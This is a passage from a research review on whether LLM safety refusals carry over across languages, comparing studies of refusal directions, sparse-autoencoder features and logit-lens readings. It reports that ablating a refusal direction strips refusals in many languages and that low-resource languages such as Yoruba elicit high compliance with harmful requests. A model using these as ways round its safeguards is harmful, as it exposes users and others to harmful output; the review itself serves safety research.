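Yoruba has by far the highest rate of compliance with harmful requests in all three models. Among the other languages, the model matters about as much as the language, since Qwen2.5-7B answers more harmful requests in English than Gemma-2-9B does in Korean. Wang and colleagues call a language "safety-aligned" if the model refuses reliably in it, and they flag compliance rates above 10%. But they still treat German, Chinese and Thai as safety-aligned in Qwen2.5-7B, where all three exceed 10%, so the threshold isn't a strict cutoff.

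The team computed refusal directions from English and then from German, Chinese and Thai, three languages from different families and with different scripts. Removing any one of these directions greatly reduced refusals in every language where the models had been refusing.

The opposite intervention, adding a direction, made the models refuse more. With the English direction, Gemma-2-9B's compliance rate fell to 0% in most languages, and in Yoruba it fell from 58% (slightly higher than the figure in the table) to 28%. The German and Thai directions were about as effective. So when Gemma-2-9B answers a harmful request in Yoruba, it is often still able to refuse, but the request didn't trigger a refusal. The remaining 28% shows that adding the direction isn't always enough.

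However, adding a direction can also make models refuse harmless requests, so a refusal produced this way doesn't show that the model recognizes harm. The Yoruba result therefore supports a shared control over refusal more directly than a shared representation of harm.

### How similar and how separate the states are

To explain why refusal directions transfer between languages, Wang and colleagues measured their cosine similarity. They took the refusal direction from one language at the layer where it worked best and compared it with the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in another language at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was consistently high and peaked near layer 12. It peaked at about layers 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B and 19 to 23 in Gemma-2-9B.

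The height of these peaks is more informative than their location, which mostly reflects the layer the researchers took the direction from. A direction taken from layer 12 will tend to match other vectors from layer 12 best, even within one language, because the representation changes with depth.

If the directions are nearly parallel, something else must explain why refusals fail more often in some languages. Wang and colleagues propose that harmful and harmless prompts are less separate outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score. For a prompt whose average distance to its own group is $a$ and to the other group is $b$, the score is

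$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A prompt at an average distance of 3 from its own group and 4 from the other scores 0.25. Averaged over all prompts, the score approaches 1 for two tight, distant groups and is close to 0 for groups that overlap. The scores at the layer that supplied the refusal direction were:

| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
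| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the clearest separation between harmful and harmless prompts in every model, as measured by silhouette score, but the scores don't explain the compliance rates. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yoruba scores higher than German, although the model answers 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The paper attributes this to Yoruba's harmful prompts forming a compact group, which raises the score even if that group lies close to the harmless one. If so, the silhouette score is a poor measure of the separation that matters for refusal.

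More direct evidence comes from the team's plot of the states, where the harmful prompts that the models answered fell between the harmless prompts and the harmful ones that the models refused. The researchers then shifted the states of the answered prompts by the average difference between the two harmful groups. In six languages (German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Chinese), this restored refusal in at least 75% of cases. Many failures in these languages therefore seem to occur because the prompts' states fall short of a boundary that the languages share.

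Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, provide stronger evidence that recognition of harm is shared. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and computed one harm direction from ten languages with plenty of training text, including English, German, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. They then used that direction to score prompts in the other 13 languages. In most languages, including some where the model seldom refused, a random harmful prompt had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one. Harmful prompts scored lower in the languages with the least training text, as one would expect if those prompts fall short of the boundary.

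### Do shared directions rule out a pivot?

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* treats the advantage of English topic vectors as evidence for an English-centered space. By the same standard, the refusal results are evidence against one. If a German or Thai direction works as well as an English one, English has no special status at that layer, at least for refusal. In further support, Aziz and colleagues found that the ten-language direction influenced refusals more than the English direction in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and about equally in Llama-3.1-8B.

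This argument has two problems. First, any one of the three directions was enough to bring compliance to zero in most languages, and since the effect can't get any larger than that, the experiment can't show whether one direction is stronger there. It would be fairer to add a small multiple of each direction, so that refusals rise only partway, and check whether the English one raises them more.

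The second problem would remain even if the directions turned out to be exactly equal. Researchers compute each direction by subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average *in the same language*. Anything the two averages have in common disappears, including a constant lean toward English. Suppose the first coordinate of a state measures harm and the second measures its lean toward English:

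- In a space biased toward English, the Thai averages might be (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0).
- In a language-neutral space, they might be (5, 0) and (1, 0). The difference is again (4, 0).

The directions are identical, so they can't reveal which kind of space the model has.

Parallel directions are in fact what the English-pivot hypothesis predicts. Applying the earlier formula, $h_L = a_L h_{\text{EN}} + u_L$, to both harmful and harmless prompts (with the same $a_L$) and subtracting the averages gives

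$$r_L = a_L\, r_{\text{EN}} + \Delta u_L$$

Here $r_L$ and $r_{\text{EN}}$ are the directions for language $L$ and for English, and $\Delta u_L$ is the difference between the average remainders $u_L$. If the remainder has little to do with harm, $\Delta u_L$ is small, and $r_L$ points the same way as $r_{\text{EN}}$ but is shorter when $a_L$ is below 1. The two directions would be interchangeable after rescaling to the same length.

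Kompella and Mahajan's measurements of Sarvam-30B give some support to each side. The harm direction has a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and this difference would fit an $a_L$ of about 0.6. But the directions for the Indian languages have a cosine of about 0.95 with one another and only 0.90 with English. If the space were centered on English, they should be closer to English than to one another. Neither result is decisive, because a model may represent harm more weakly in any language it knows less well, and the Indian languages may resemble one another for reasons unrelated to harm.

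Shared directions are evidence against safety mechanisms that are entirely separate for each language. They also make it unlikely that refusal depends on something only English prompts can supply. Experiments that change the training data can test the role of English more directly. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that safety training without English examples worked at least as well overall as English-only training, although the training without English used eleven times as many examples. When they trained on a single language, English worked best.

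### Languages that already refuse

Wang and colleagues limit their claim to "safety-aligned languages" in their paper's title, and their method has a similar restriction. Before computing each direction, they discarded the harmful prompts that didn't appear to trigger refusal. They judged this by comparing the probability that the model's first output token was a typical refusal opening, such as "I" in English or "Ich" in German, with the probability that it was any other token.

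This filter makes sense for finding what drives refusal, but it changes what the similarity between languages means. The directions show that refused prompts look alike across languages. They provide little evidence about the harmful prompts that a model answers, which are the majority in Yoruba and are the ones an account of failed inheritance has to explain. If the prompts used to compute the directions behaved like the test prompts, the filter would have removed about four in five of the Yoruba prompts for Llama-3.1-8B.

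The filter also mixes recognition of harm with refusal, because it keeps only the harmful prompts that the model was about to refuse. The researchers acknowledge that they analyze a step that comes after the model identifies harm. When Llama-3.1-8B refused Yoruba requests, its most distinctive opening was "I", which suggests that it often refused them in English. A "Yoruba" direction computed from such prompts may therefore partly represent the start of an English refusal.

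The direction from Yoruba transferred poorly to most other languages, though somewhat better in Gemma-2-9B, the model that refused most often in Yoruba. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B. A direction from Belarusian, in which the model refuses about three quarters of harmful requests, worked nearly as well as the English one in most cases, while directions from Bashkir and Tajik, in which it refuses very few, had no reliable effect. The poor transfer may reflect noise rather than separate safety mechanisms, because a direction computed from very few refusals, or from prompts that mostly produce none, is likely to be noisy. Either way, the evidence for universal refusal comes almost entirely from languages where safety training had already succeeded. Oppong and colleagues found less than 10% of the English refusal signal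 in most of their tests on four African languages, and they reject the idea of a universal representation of harm for those languages.

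## The case that safety is partly specific to each language

Even if refusal directions transfer between languages, some safety processing may be specific to one language. Each direction is an average over many prompts, so it can miss features that matter only in one language, such as Hindi. A model could also recognize harm the same way in every language but turn that recognition into a refusal differently in each.

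### Features that predict a harmful answer

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) looked for such features with a sparse autoencoder at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They machine-translated 7,745 potentially harmful questions about technology from TechHazardQA, an English dataset, into Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. The models answered the questions, and three other language models voted on whether each answer was harmful.

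The researchers then ranked the features by mutual information. If $s$ is how active a feature is at the last token of the prompt and $y$ is the label of the answer, this is

$$I(s; y) = \sum_{s,\,y} p(s, y)\,\log\frac{p(s, y)}{p(s)\,p(y)}$$

If half the answers are harmful, a feature that is active before all the harmful answers and none of the others has a mutual information of 1 bit, while one that is active before three quarters of the harmful answers and one quarter of the others has 0.19 bits. For each language and layer, Upadhyaya and Sikdar kept the five best features that were more active before harmful answers ("harm features") and the five best that were more active before harmless ones ("harmless features").

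These names are somewhat misleading because the ranking favors features that reflect the decision to answer or refuse over features that recognize harm. All the questions are potentially harmful, so a feature that recognized harm in every one of them would be equally active in both groups and score close to zero. The ranking may also favor features that reflect confusion, because the judges' instructions count incoherent answers as safe.

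The scores were close to zero in the first third of the layers in every model. In Qwen and Gemma, both kinds of feature peaked in the last third in all eight languages. In Llama, 13 of the 16 peaks were in the last third, and the earliest was at layer 14, for Vietnamese harmless features. One would expect a decision to produce late peaks, but they are also partly unavoidable because the last layers hold the first word of the answer, and a typical refusal opening reveals the label.

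### Sharing between languages

To see whether languages use the same features, Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared the top five from each pair of languages. One measure, the Jaccard overlap, divides the number of features in both sets by the number in either. Two sets of five with three features in common score 3/7, or 0.43. The other measure compares the directions that the features write into the residual stream, so it also detects different features that do nearly the same thing:

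$$\text{DecCos}(A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\max_{j \in B}\cos(w_i, w_j)$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction for feature $i$. Each feature in the first set is matched with its closest counterpart in the second.

Languages shared almost no features in the early layers, where no Jaccard overlap exceeded 0.10. Overlap rose in the middle third, reaching 0.43 between German and Chinese harmless features in Gemma. In Llama and Gemma, overlap peaked there, before the layers where the features best predicted the answer. This suggests that these two models process shared content first and then determine the answer in a more language-specific way. Kompella and Mahajan likewise report language-specific routing late in Sarvam-30B. Qwen doesn't fit this pattern, because its overlap kept rising to the end, with a value of 0.60 between Indonesian and Vietnamese harmless features.

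English was the most isolated of the eight languages. In the late layers, its highest cosine similarity with any other language was 0.09 in Llama, 0.10 in Gemma and 0.25 in Qwen, while other pairs in Qwen reached 0.75. This counts against the English-pivot hypothesis, which predicts that English would be the least isolated.

There are more mundane explanations, though. The autoencoders probably learned mostly from English text, so they may divide English content into finer features than content in other languages. The models also refuse different questions in different languages, so the harmful and harmless groups don't contain the same questions in English as in Hindi. Five features per language is also a small sample.

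### Side effects on the output language

Upadhyaya and Sikdar also identified the features that best distinguish the language of a prompt and compared their directions with those of the safety features. In the late layers, the average cosine similarity between harm features and language features was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but only 0.08 to 0.13 in Gemma.

Gemma's difference from Llama and Qwen may come from the autoencoders rather than the models. The researchers trained their own autoencoders for Llama and Qwen, with about 33,000 and 115,000 features per layer. For Gemma they used Gemma Scope, a public set with about 16,000 features per layer, trained on the version of Gemma without chat training. Earlier work found that such autoencoders carry over well to chat models, but it is hard to attribute the difference to Gemma when its autoencoders were also different.

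If safety and language features point in similar directions, changing one should disturb the other. The researchers tested this by altering features at one layer during the first 100 tokens of each answer:

| Intervention | Model | Cosine | Harmful answers | Highly fluent answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off Hindi harm features | Llama | 0.52 | 27% → 8% | 76% |
| Turn off Hindi harm features | Qwen | 0.54 | 51% → 20% | 79% |
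| Turn off Hindi harm features | Gemma | 0.04 | 11% → 8% | 95% |
| Strengthen German harmless features | Llama | 0.09 | 28% → 16% | 92% |
| Replace Vietnamese features with Chinese | Llama | 0.03 | 26% → 20% | 98% |
| Replace Vietnamese features with Chinese | Gemma | 0.22 | 10% → 8% | 90% |
| Replace Vietnamese features with Chinese | Qwen | 0.81 | 20% → 16% | 64% |

The cosine in the Hindi and German rows compares safety features with language features, while in the Vietnamese rows it compares the safety features of the two languages. Where the cosine was high, the models shifted away from the prompt's language. Llama and Qwen wrote much less Hindi after the first intervention, while Gemma kept writing in Hindi. In the Vietnamese test, the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen and by less than one percentage point in Llama. Qwen once refused a Vietnamese request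 in Chinese.

The judges counted incoherent text as safe, so some of the fall in harmful Hindi answers may come from incoherent answers instead of refusals.

A follow-up in Qwen gives better evidence of how far safety depends on language. When the researchers chose safety features at nearly right angles to the language features, the model kept writing Vietnamese, and harmful answers fell by 2.4 points instead of 4.0. More than half of the effect therefore didn't require a change of language.

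In their discussion, Upadhyaya and Sikdar say that harmless features depend more on language than harm features do in Llama and Qwen, which would make refusal harder to transfer than harm detection. But their measurements suggest that harmless features are shared more across languages. In Llama's late layers, cosines between languages reached 0.28 for harmless features and 0.17 for harm features.

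### How much of the English signal four African languages retain

Oppong and colleagues make a stronger claim about languages with much less training text. They translated questions from an English safety dataset, Do-Not-Answer, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a second version of each question adapted to local usage. Some adaptations are slight, as in a pair of Swahili questions that differ only in the word for "fake", which is "bandia" in the literal version and "feki" in the localized one.

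The team computed a harm direction for each language from the final-token states, without rescaling its length. If $r_{\text{EN}}$ is the English direction and $r_L$ the one for language $L$, the share of the English signal that the other language retains is

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{EN}} \cdot r_L}{r_{\text{EN}} \cdot r_{\text{EN}}} \times 100\%$$

For literal Swahili prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the numerator is 4.73 and the denominator is 17.32, which gives 27.3%. This percentage is also the cosine between the Swahili and English directions (0.46) multiplied by the ratio of their lengths (0.59). The Swahili direction is therefore only partly aligned with the English one, and it is also shorter. A negative result would mean that the harmful prompts scored lower than the safe ones along the English direction.

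At layer 16, the literal prompts gave these values:

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Swahili in Llama is the only case above 10%. Localized wording changed each value by about three points at most, so cultural phrasing isn't the main reason the values are low.

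The cosines between the directions for literal and localized prompts ranged from 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models encode the concepts without passing them to the safety mechanism. But both directions are computed by subtracting the same safe average, which pushes the cosine up. For example, if the safe average is (0, 0) and the harmful averages are (10, 1) and (10, −1), the cosine is 0.98, whatever the second coordinate represents.

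### Retention and actual refusals

The study doesn't establish that low retention causes missing refusals. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and recommend activation patching as a next step.

They also computed the probability that a model would produce one of several standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani", rather than counting refusals, because they consider automatic judges unreliable in these languages. For literal prompts, the average over models was 3.57% in Hausa, 0.23% in Twi, 0.22% in Swahili and 0.18% in Amharic. They give no English figure for comparison and no separate figures for each model and language. The averages don't rise with retention either. Hausa retained almost none of the English signal but had by far the highest refusal probability, while Swahili had the highest average retention and nearly the lowest refusal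 probability.

Aziz and colleagues did count refusals in two of these languages, using different prompts:

| Model | Language | Retained component | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Swahili | 27.3% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Amharic | −7.4% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Swahili | −1.1% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Amharic | −1.2% | 4.4% |

The Llama rows fit the idea that retention matters, but the Qwen rows don't. Qwen refused five times as often in Swahili as in Amharic, although retention was the same in both. Four pairs are too few to settle the question.

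The retained component can also miss information about harm. Oppong and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from safe English prompts and applied them to prompts in the African languages. In Mistral, the classifiers gave harmful Swahili prompts a fairly high probability of being unsafe, even though the retained component was negative.

Some failures had little to do with safety. Qwen replied to Twi questions in French, saying they seemed to be in Wolof, and Mistral answered Amharic prompts with strings that aren't Amharic words. The paper's main example of a model that understands a request but doesn't refuse is Mistral answering a harmful question in Swahili. However, the note beside it records only a limited understanding of the prompt.

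### Language-specific processing outside safety

In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) describe a similar problem with ordinary knowledge and reasoning. They gave multiple-choice questions in many languages to three sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen2.5. They used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the answer choices in the question's language and in English.

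Lim and colleagues found that English was more probable in the middle layers of Gemma's 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and the smallest Qwen. In the larger models, the language of the question tended to be more probable, and in Gemma-2-27B it was more probable from layer 22 onward. This is compatible with Schut and colleagues' finding that the same model routes most words through English, because they counted any matching English word, while Lim and colleagues compared the languages' probabilities at each layer.

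Within a model, a stronger lean toward the question's own language was generally associated with lower accuracy and less knowledge carried over from other languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between this lean and accuracy was −0.9 on a 10-language test and −0.7 on a 15-language test, but only −0.2 on a 122-language test. These correlations don't establish causation, because a model may lean less toward English in languages it knows badly.

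Steering provides some causal evidence. Lim and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's internal states for 50 questions in English and in another language, then added it while the model answered in that language. This raised accuracy in the smaller models, and subtracting it lowered accuracy. The larger models gained less, and Qwen2.5-32B sometimes became more consistent with English but less accurate. Lim and colleagues suggest that large models have room to store the same knowledge separately in several languages. None of these experiments measured refusals, but if the same applies to safety, results from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters may understate how language-specific refusals are in larger ones.

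### Why two studies of refusal disagree

Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel refusal directions in the same Llama and Qwen models where Oppong and colleagues found almost no shared signal. The studies differ in several ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages besides English | 13, mostly with plenty of text | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili |
| Harmful prompts | only those that seemed to trigger refusal | all |
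| Harmless prompts | translations of one English set | different datasets for different languages |
| Layer | the one with the most effect on refusal | 16 in every model |
| Evidence | interventions and cosines | projections and classifiers |

English is the only language the studies have in common, and Wang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* supports this warning. At the chosen layer, the refusal directions for Tajik, Yoruba and Bashkir diverged from the English one, while the Belarusian direction stayed close to it.

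Even so, adding the English direction reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) also reports that steering with the English direction restored refusals in Yoruba without affecting harmless requests. Oppong and colleagues measured only how much a language's own prompts activate the English direction, so low retention doesn't show that the shared mechanism is absent.

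When a model rarely refuses harmful requests in a language, filtering out the prompts it answers can give the opposite impression of how much of the English signal it retains. Suppose that refused prompts retain 80% of the signal and answered ones retain 10%. If the model refuses 5% of harmful requests, the average over all of them is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.5%, while the average over refused prompts alone is 80%. In a language where the model refuses 90% of requests, the unfiltered average would be 73%, so filtering would hardly matter.

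Reading every model at layer 16 could miss a signal that is strongest at another layer. Aziz and colleagues found that removing their harm direction affected refusals most at layer 10 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen. Layer 16 may therefore be a poor choice for Llama, but it is close to the best layer for Qwen, and retention was low in Qwen too.

**Harmless prompts.** This difference probably matters more than the paper's discussion suggests. Substituting the earlier formula, $r_L = a_L\, r_{\text{EN}} + \Delta u_L$, into the retained component (written as a fraction) gives

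$$a_L + \frac{r_{\text{EN}} \cdot \Delta u_L}{r_{\text{EN}} \cdot r_{\text{EN}}}$$

The first term is the share of the English state that the language reproduces. The second term is small only if harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in the same way in both languages. Oppong and colleagues took their safe English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, but their safe Twi prompts from a collection of parallel English and Twi text. The Twi direction may therefore partly reflect the contrast between questions and ordinary sentences. Such a mismatch can raise the result or lower it, even below zero.

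Aziz and colleagues avoided the mismatch by translating the same harmless prompts into every language, and kept the harmful prompts that the models answered. Their shared harm direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in Swahili and Amharic, in both Llama and Qwen. Neither filtering nor, in Qwen, the choice of layer can explain why Oppong and colleagues found so little separation, so the unmatched prompts are the most likely reason.

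The best support for a language-specific failure is that Qwen often doesn't refuse harmful Amharic prompts even when the harm is detectable in its internal states and that signal is strengthened. Aziz and colleagues calibrated a classifier on 32 harmful and 32 harmless Amharic examples, and it then recognized 83.6% of harmful Amharic prompts from Qwen's internal states. They added the harm direction whenever the classifier detected harm, but 52.1% of all the harmful prompts were detected and still not refused. In Gemma, the equivalent figure across six low-resource languages was 0.6%.

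A fairer test of the disagreement would use matched translations and measure retention at every layer, separately for refused and answered prompts. This would show whether the answered prompts fail to reach the shared representation or reach it and still aren't refused.

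## Is the English signal real or produced by the lens?

Much of the evidence for an English pivot comes from English words that the logit lens finds in the middle layers. Researchers who read the same layers with other tools often find less English, and sometimes almost none. If the English stage exists only in the readout, safety behavior can't depend on it.

### What the two lenses leave out

The token-energy measurements by Wendler and colleagues showed that the logit lens reads only part of a state. The softmax can also turn a slight preference in the state's direction into a high probability. In the toy vocabulary, with "flower" at (2, 1) and "花" at (2, −1), the state (1, 0.1) gives "flower" 55%. The state (10, 1) has the same direction but is ten times as long, and it gives "flower" 88%. A high English probability therefore shows that English scores higher than the alternatives, but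 not how strongly the state's direction favors it.

The tuned lens can err in the other direction, because its training rewards using any information that helps predict the output, including information about the output's language.

A tuned lens can erase an English stage in this way. Suppose a third coordinate records the language that the prompt asks for, with −1 for Chinese and 1 for English. The middle state for the "fleur" prompt is (1, 0.5, −1). Both tokens are zero in the third coordinate, so the logit lens gives "flower" 73%. The later layers then add 1.5 times the third coordinate to the second, producing (1, −1, −1), which gives "花" 88%. A tuned lens can learn the same rule and apply it at the middle layer, so it also gives "花" 88% there. This correctly predicts the final output but hides the middle state's lean toward English.

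Belrose and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on the tuned lens's predictions also influence the model's own predictions. This is a good reason to use the tuned lens to find out when a model has the information it needs for its answer, but a weaker reason to use it to identify the language in which the model represents that information.

### Lenses trained on different languages

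In *Indic-TunedLens*, Panchal, Varshney and colleagues (2026) trained a tuned lens on English and ten other languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Nepali. They applied it to Sarvam-1, a 28-layer model for Indian languages, and measured how often the lens's top token matched the model's final prediction. In the first half of the network, the logit lens matched less than 2% of the time for most of the Indian languages. The tuned lens matched 11% of the time for Telugu and 10% for Gujarati at layer 1, then 3–6% for Indian languages in the middle layers. They conclude that these languages are hard to read because of the projection into the vocabulary, not because of the model's internal processing.

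These scores can't show whether there is an English stage, because training the lens to match the final output should raise its agreement with that output, whatever the middle layers contain. The scores also may not measure quite what the paper defines, since the logit lens's agreement drops sharply at the final layer, where its reading and the model's output should be identical.

On one Hindi exam question, a standard tuned lens designed for English-centric models favored English tokens, while the new lens, applied to the same model, produced more Hindi ones. This suggests that the lens's training text affects the language it finds.

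He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, tested this directly, mostly with a newer tool called the Jacobian lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced this lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It measures how a small change to a state at layer $\ell$ would change the final state, at the same token or a later one, averaged over many texts:

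$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}^{t'}}{\partial h_\ell^{t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Researchers multiply a state by this matrix before applying the unembedding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, explains that the result describes how the state influences the model's outputs, whereas the logit and tuned lenses mainly estimate the next token. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Chinese prompt, they obtained English words from its middle layers and took them as evidence that it was computing in English.

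He et al. computed Jacobian lenses separately from English and Chinese web text, then used both to read the same states. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses disagreed about the top token on 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Lenses computed from different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1–10%. In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51–80% of prompts. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, one lens gave "London" and the other "伦敦" from the same state at layer 26. Lenses closely related to the tuned lens also disagreed.

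When a lens is fitted to a particular body of text, the language of its top token is poor evidence of the language the model computes in. The plain logit lens doesn't have this problem because it needs no separate fitting. But it uses the model's own unembedding, which may favor English if the model was trained mostly on English text.

He and colleagues split the rows of the unembedding matrix into shared components and checked which one contributed most to each lens's top score. When the English and Chinese lenses chose different tokens, the same component contributed most to both top scores in 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral. This fits a hidden state that mostly carries a concept, which a lens can turn into either language.

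### Three probes on the same states

Bayazit and colleagues made the broadest comparison of measuring tools, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. For ordinary text, they read the model's states over a five-position window in the middle of the prompt. This is more useful for a theory of safety than a reading at the last token, because a request's harmfulness has to register while the model is processing it.

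The researchers used the logit lens and the tuned lens to generate short continuations from each layer, then had a classifier identify the language. A third probe used no vocabulary. For each layer, they recorded the model's states on up to 100 prompts per language and fitted a Gaussian distribution to each language's states, which together formed a Gaussian mixture model. They then calculated how likely a new state was to belong to each language's distribution.

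Each probe yields a probability $q(\ell)$ for every candidate language $\ell$, which Bayazit and colleagues summarize in three ways:

$$H = -\sum_{\ell} q(\ell)\log q(\ell), \qquad D = \max_{\ell} q(\ell), \qquad P = \Pr\left[\arg\max_{\ell} q(\ell) \neq \ell_x\right]$$

The entropy $H$ is high when probability is spread over many languages. The dominance $D$ is the probability of the leading language. The pivot rate $P$ is the share of prompts for which the leading language differs from the prompt's own language, $\ell_x$. If a probe gives a Turkish prompt 50% English, 30% Turkish and 20% French, the entropy is about 1.5 bits, the dominance is 0.5 and the prompt counts as a pivot. It would also count with 34% English and 33% for each of the others, so a high pivot rate can result from narrow leads. The researchers therefore counted only pivots with a dominance of at least 0.6 when they compared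 stages of training.

They also ran 16,146 prompts for translating between nine non-English languages, counting any token that could begin the right word. They were therefore not limited to words with suitable tokens, as Wendler and colleagues were. Llama-2-7B often gave the English word a fairly high probability. The English signal was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weakest in Apertus-8B, a model designed for many languages.

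On exam questions in ten non-English languages, the raw logit lens gave English much more probability than the tuned lens or the clouds did, both of which favored the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the clouds was widest in models such as Llama-3.1-8B, particularly between 50% and 75% of the way through the network, where the logit lens still showed a strong English signal but the clouds already favored the question's language.

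Each probe has a likely bias:

| Probe | What it compares the state with | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | the vocabulary's rows in the unembedding | English, in models trained mostly on English |
| Tuned lens | the model's final prediction | the language of the output |
| Language clouds | states from prompts in each language | the language of the prompt |

The clouds have their own bias, so a low English share in them doesn't rule out an English-biased concept space. Suppose the third coordinate in the toy example marks the language of the prompt, so that Chinese prompts cluster around (1, 0.5, −1) and English ones around (1, 0.5, 1). The clouds would identify a Chinese prompt with near certainty from the third coordinate, but the logit lens would still give "flower" 73% because the states for both languages lean toward English by the same amount. A low English share in the clouds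 does make it less likely that Chinese and English prompts reach nearly identical states.

The clouds did show some English. In Llama-2, the leading language was sometimes English and sometimes another language that wasn't the prompt's. In Aya-23, English pivots became much more common at some depths and then declined. This is the best evidence in the study that the English signal isn't purely a product of the vocabulary, since the clouds don't use the unembedding. In Apertus, nearly all pivots were to languages other than English.

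Bayazit and colleagues also compared saved versions of Apertus and OLMo-2, an English-centric model, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. Throughout training, the clouds and the logit lens seldom indicated the same leading language. The researchers had expected instruction tuning, which is usually less multilingual than pretraining, to increase the English signal, but it made little difference. Results from base models may therefore be informative about the chat models that receive safety training, at least for this signal.

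### Models with a second main language

If the logit lens produced English readings regardless of the model, changing the training languages shouldn't matter much. In fact it matters a great deal:

| Model | Training text | Language shown by the logit lens before the output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow-13B | Llama-2 plus 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese | English and Japanese |
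| LLM-jp-13B | half English, half Japanese | Japanese or English, depending on the output |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | Llama-2 plus large Chinese corpora | Chinese |
| Aya-23-8B | balanced across many languages | English most strongly, plus related languages |

In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied the first three models using 166 phrases in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. They scored phrases longer than one token by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens. When LLM-jp repeated a Japanese phrase or filled a blank in a Japanese sentence, English was almost absent from its middle layers. English was more probable than Japanese when the answer was in French, but less probable when it was in Chinese.

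The Chinese result may partly reflect characters that Chinese shares with Japanese. Zhong and colleagues excluded phrases that are identical in the two languages, but a pair such as "原則" and "原则" ("principle") still begins with the same character. A model that is about to write the Chinese phrase would then also assign a high probability to the first character of the Japanese one. French and English also share a script, although the full phrases differ.

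One of their examples suggests that the favored language can affect content as well as wording. They asked the models in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. The correct answer is April, but Llama-2's later middle layers favored "nine", for September, before the answer changed. "Nine" appeared at only one layer in Swallow and not at all in LLM-jp. A single question is weak evidence, but word-for-word translation wouldn't turn April into September.

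Trinley and colleagues compared Aya-23-8B with Llama-3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B on 54 translation tasks. Aya's language probabilities differed significantly from Llama's for 8 of 13 languages. When Aya translated from English to Chinese, Japanese words appeared at layers 20 to 27. English was still the strongest language, so Aya's English signal is weaker but still present. English was also the input language in this example, which makes its presence less surprising.

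These readings also depended more on the output language than on the input language. Changing the output language significantly affected the probabilities of 12 of the 13 languages, while changing the input language significantly affected 7. The readings may therefore reflect how the model prepares its output more than how it processes its input. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of reasoning in Japanese, shows that even the link between the readings and the output is weak. A Swallow model and another model, CAT-Thinking, had similar logit-lens curves through most of the network, but in the last few layers Swallow moved toward English and CAT-Thinking moved away from it.

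The strength of the English signal seems to depend more on the balance of languages in training than on how well the model performs in them. Llama-3.1-8B has a stronger English signal than Aya-23-8B in Trinley and colleagues' tests, even though it scored higher (48.9% versus 40.1%) on the multilingual exam that Bayazit and colleagues used to rank their models.

Languages can share representations without English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models form shared internal circuits for equivalent queries in different languages even when their training data includes no English or has no dominant language. English-dominant models may still align most closely with English, but that alignment would be a bias in a shared space that would have formed without English.

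### Romanized words

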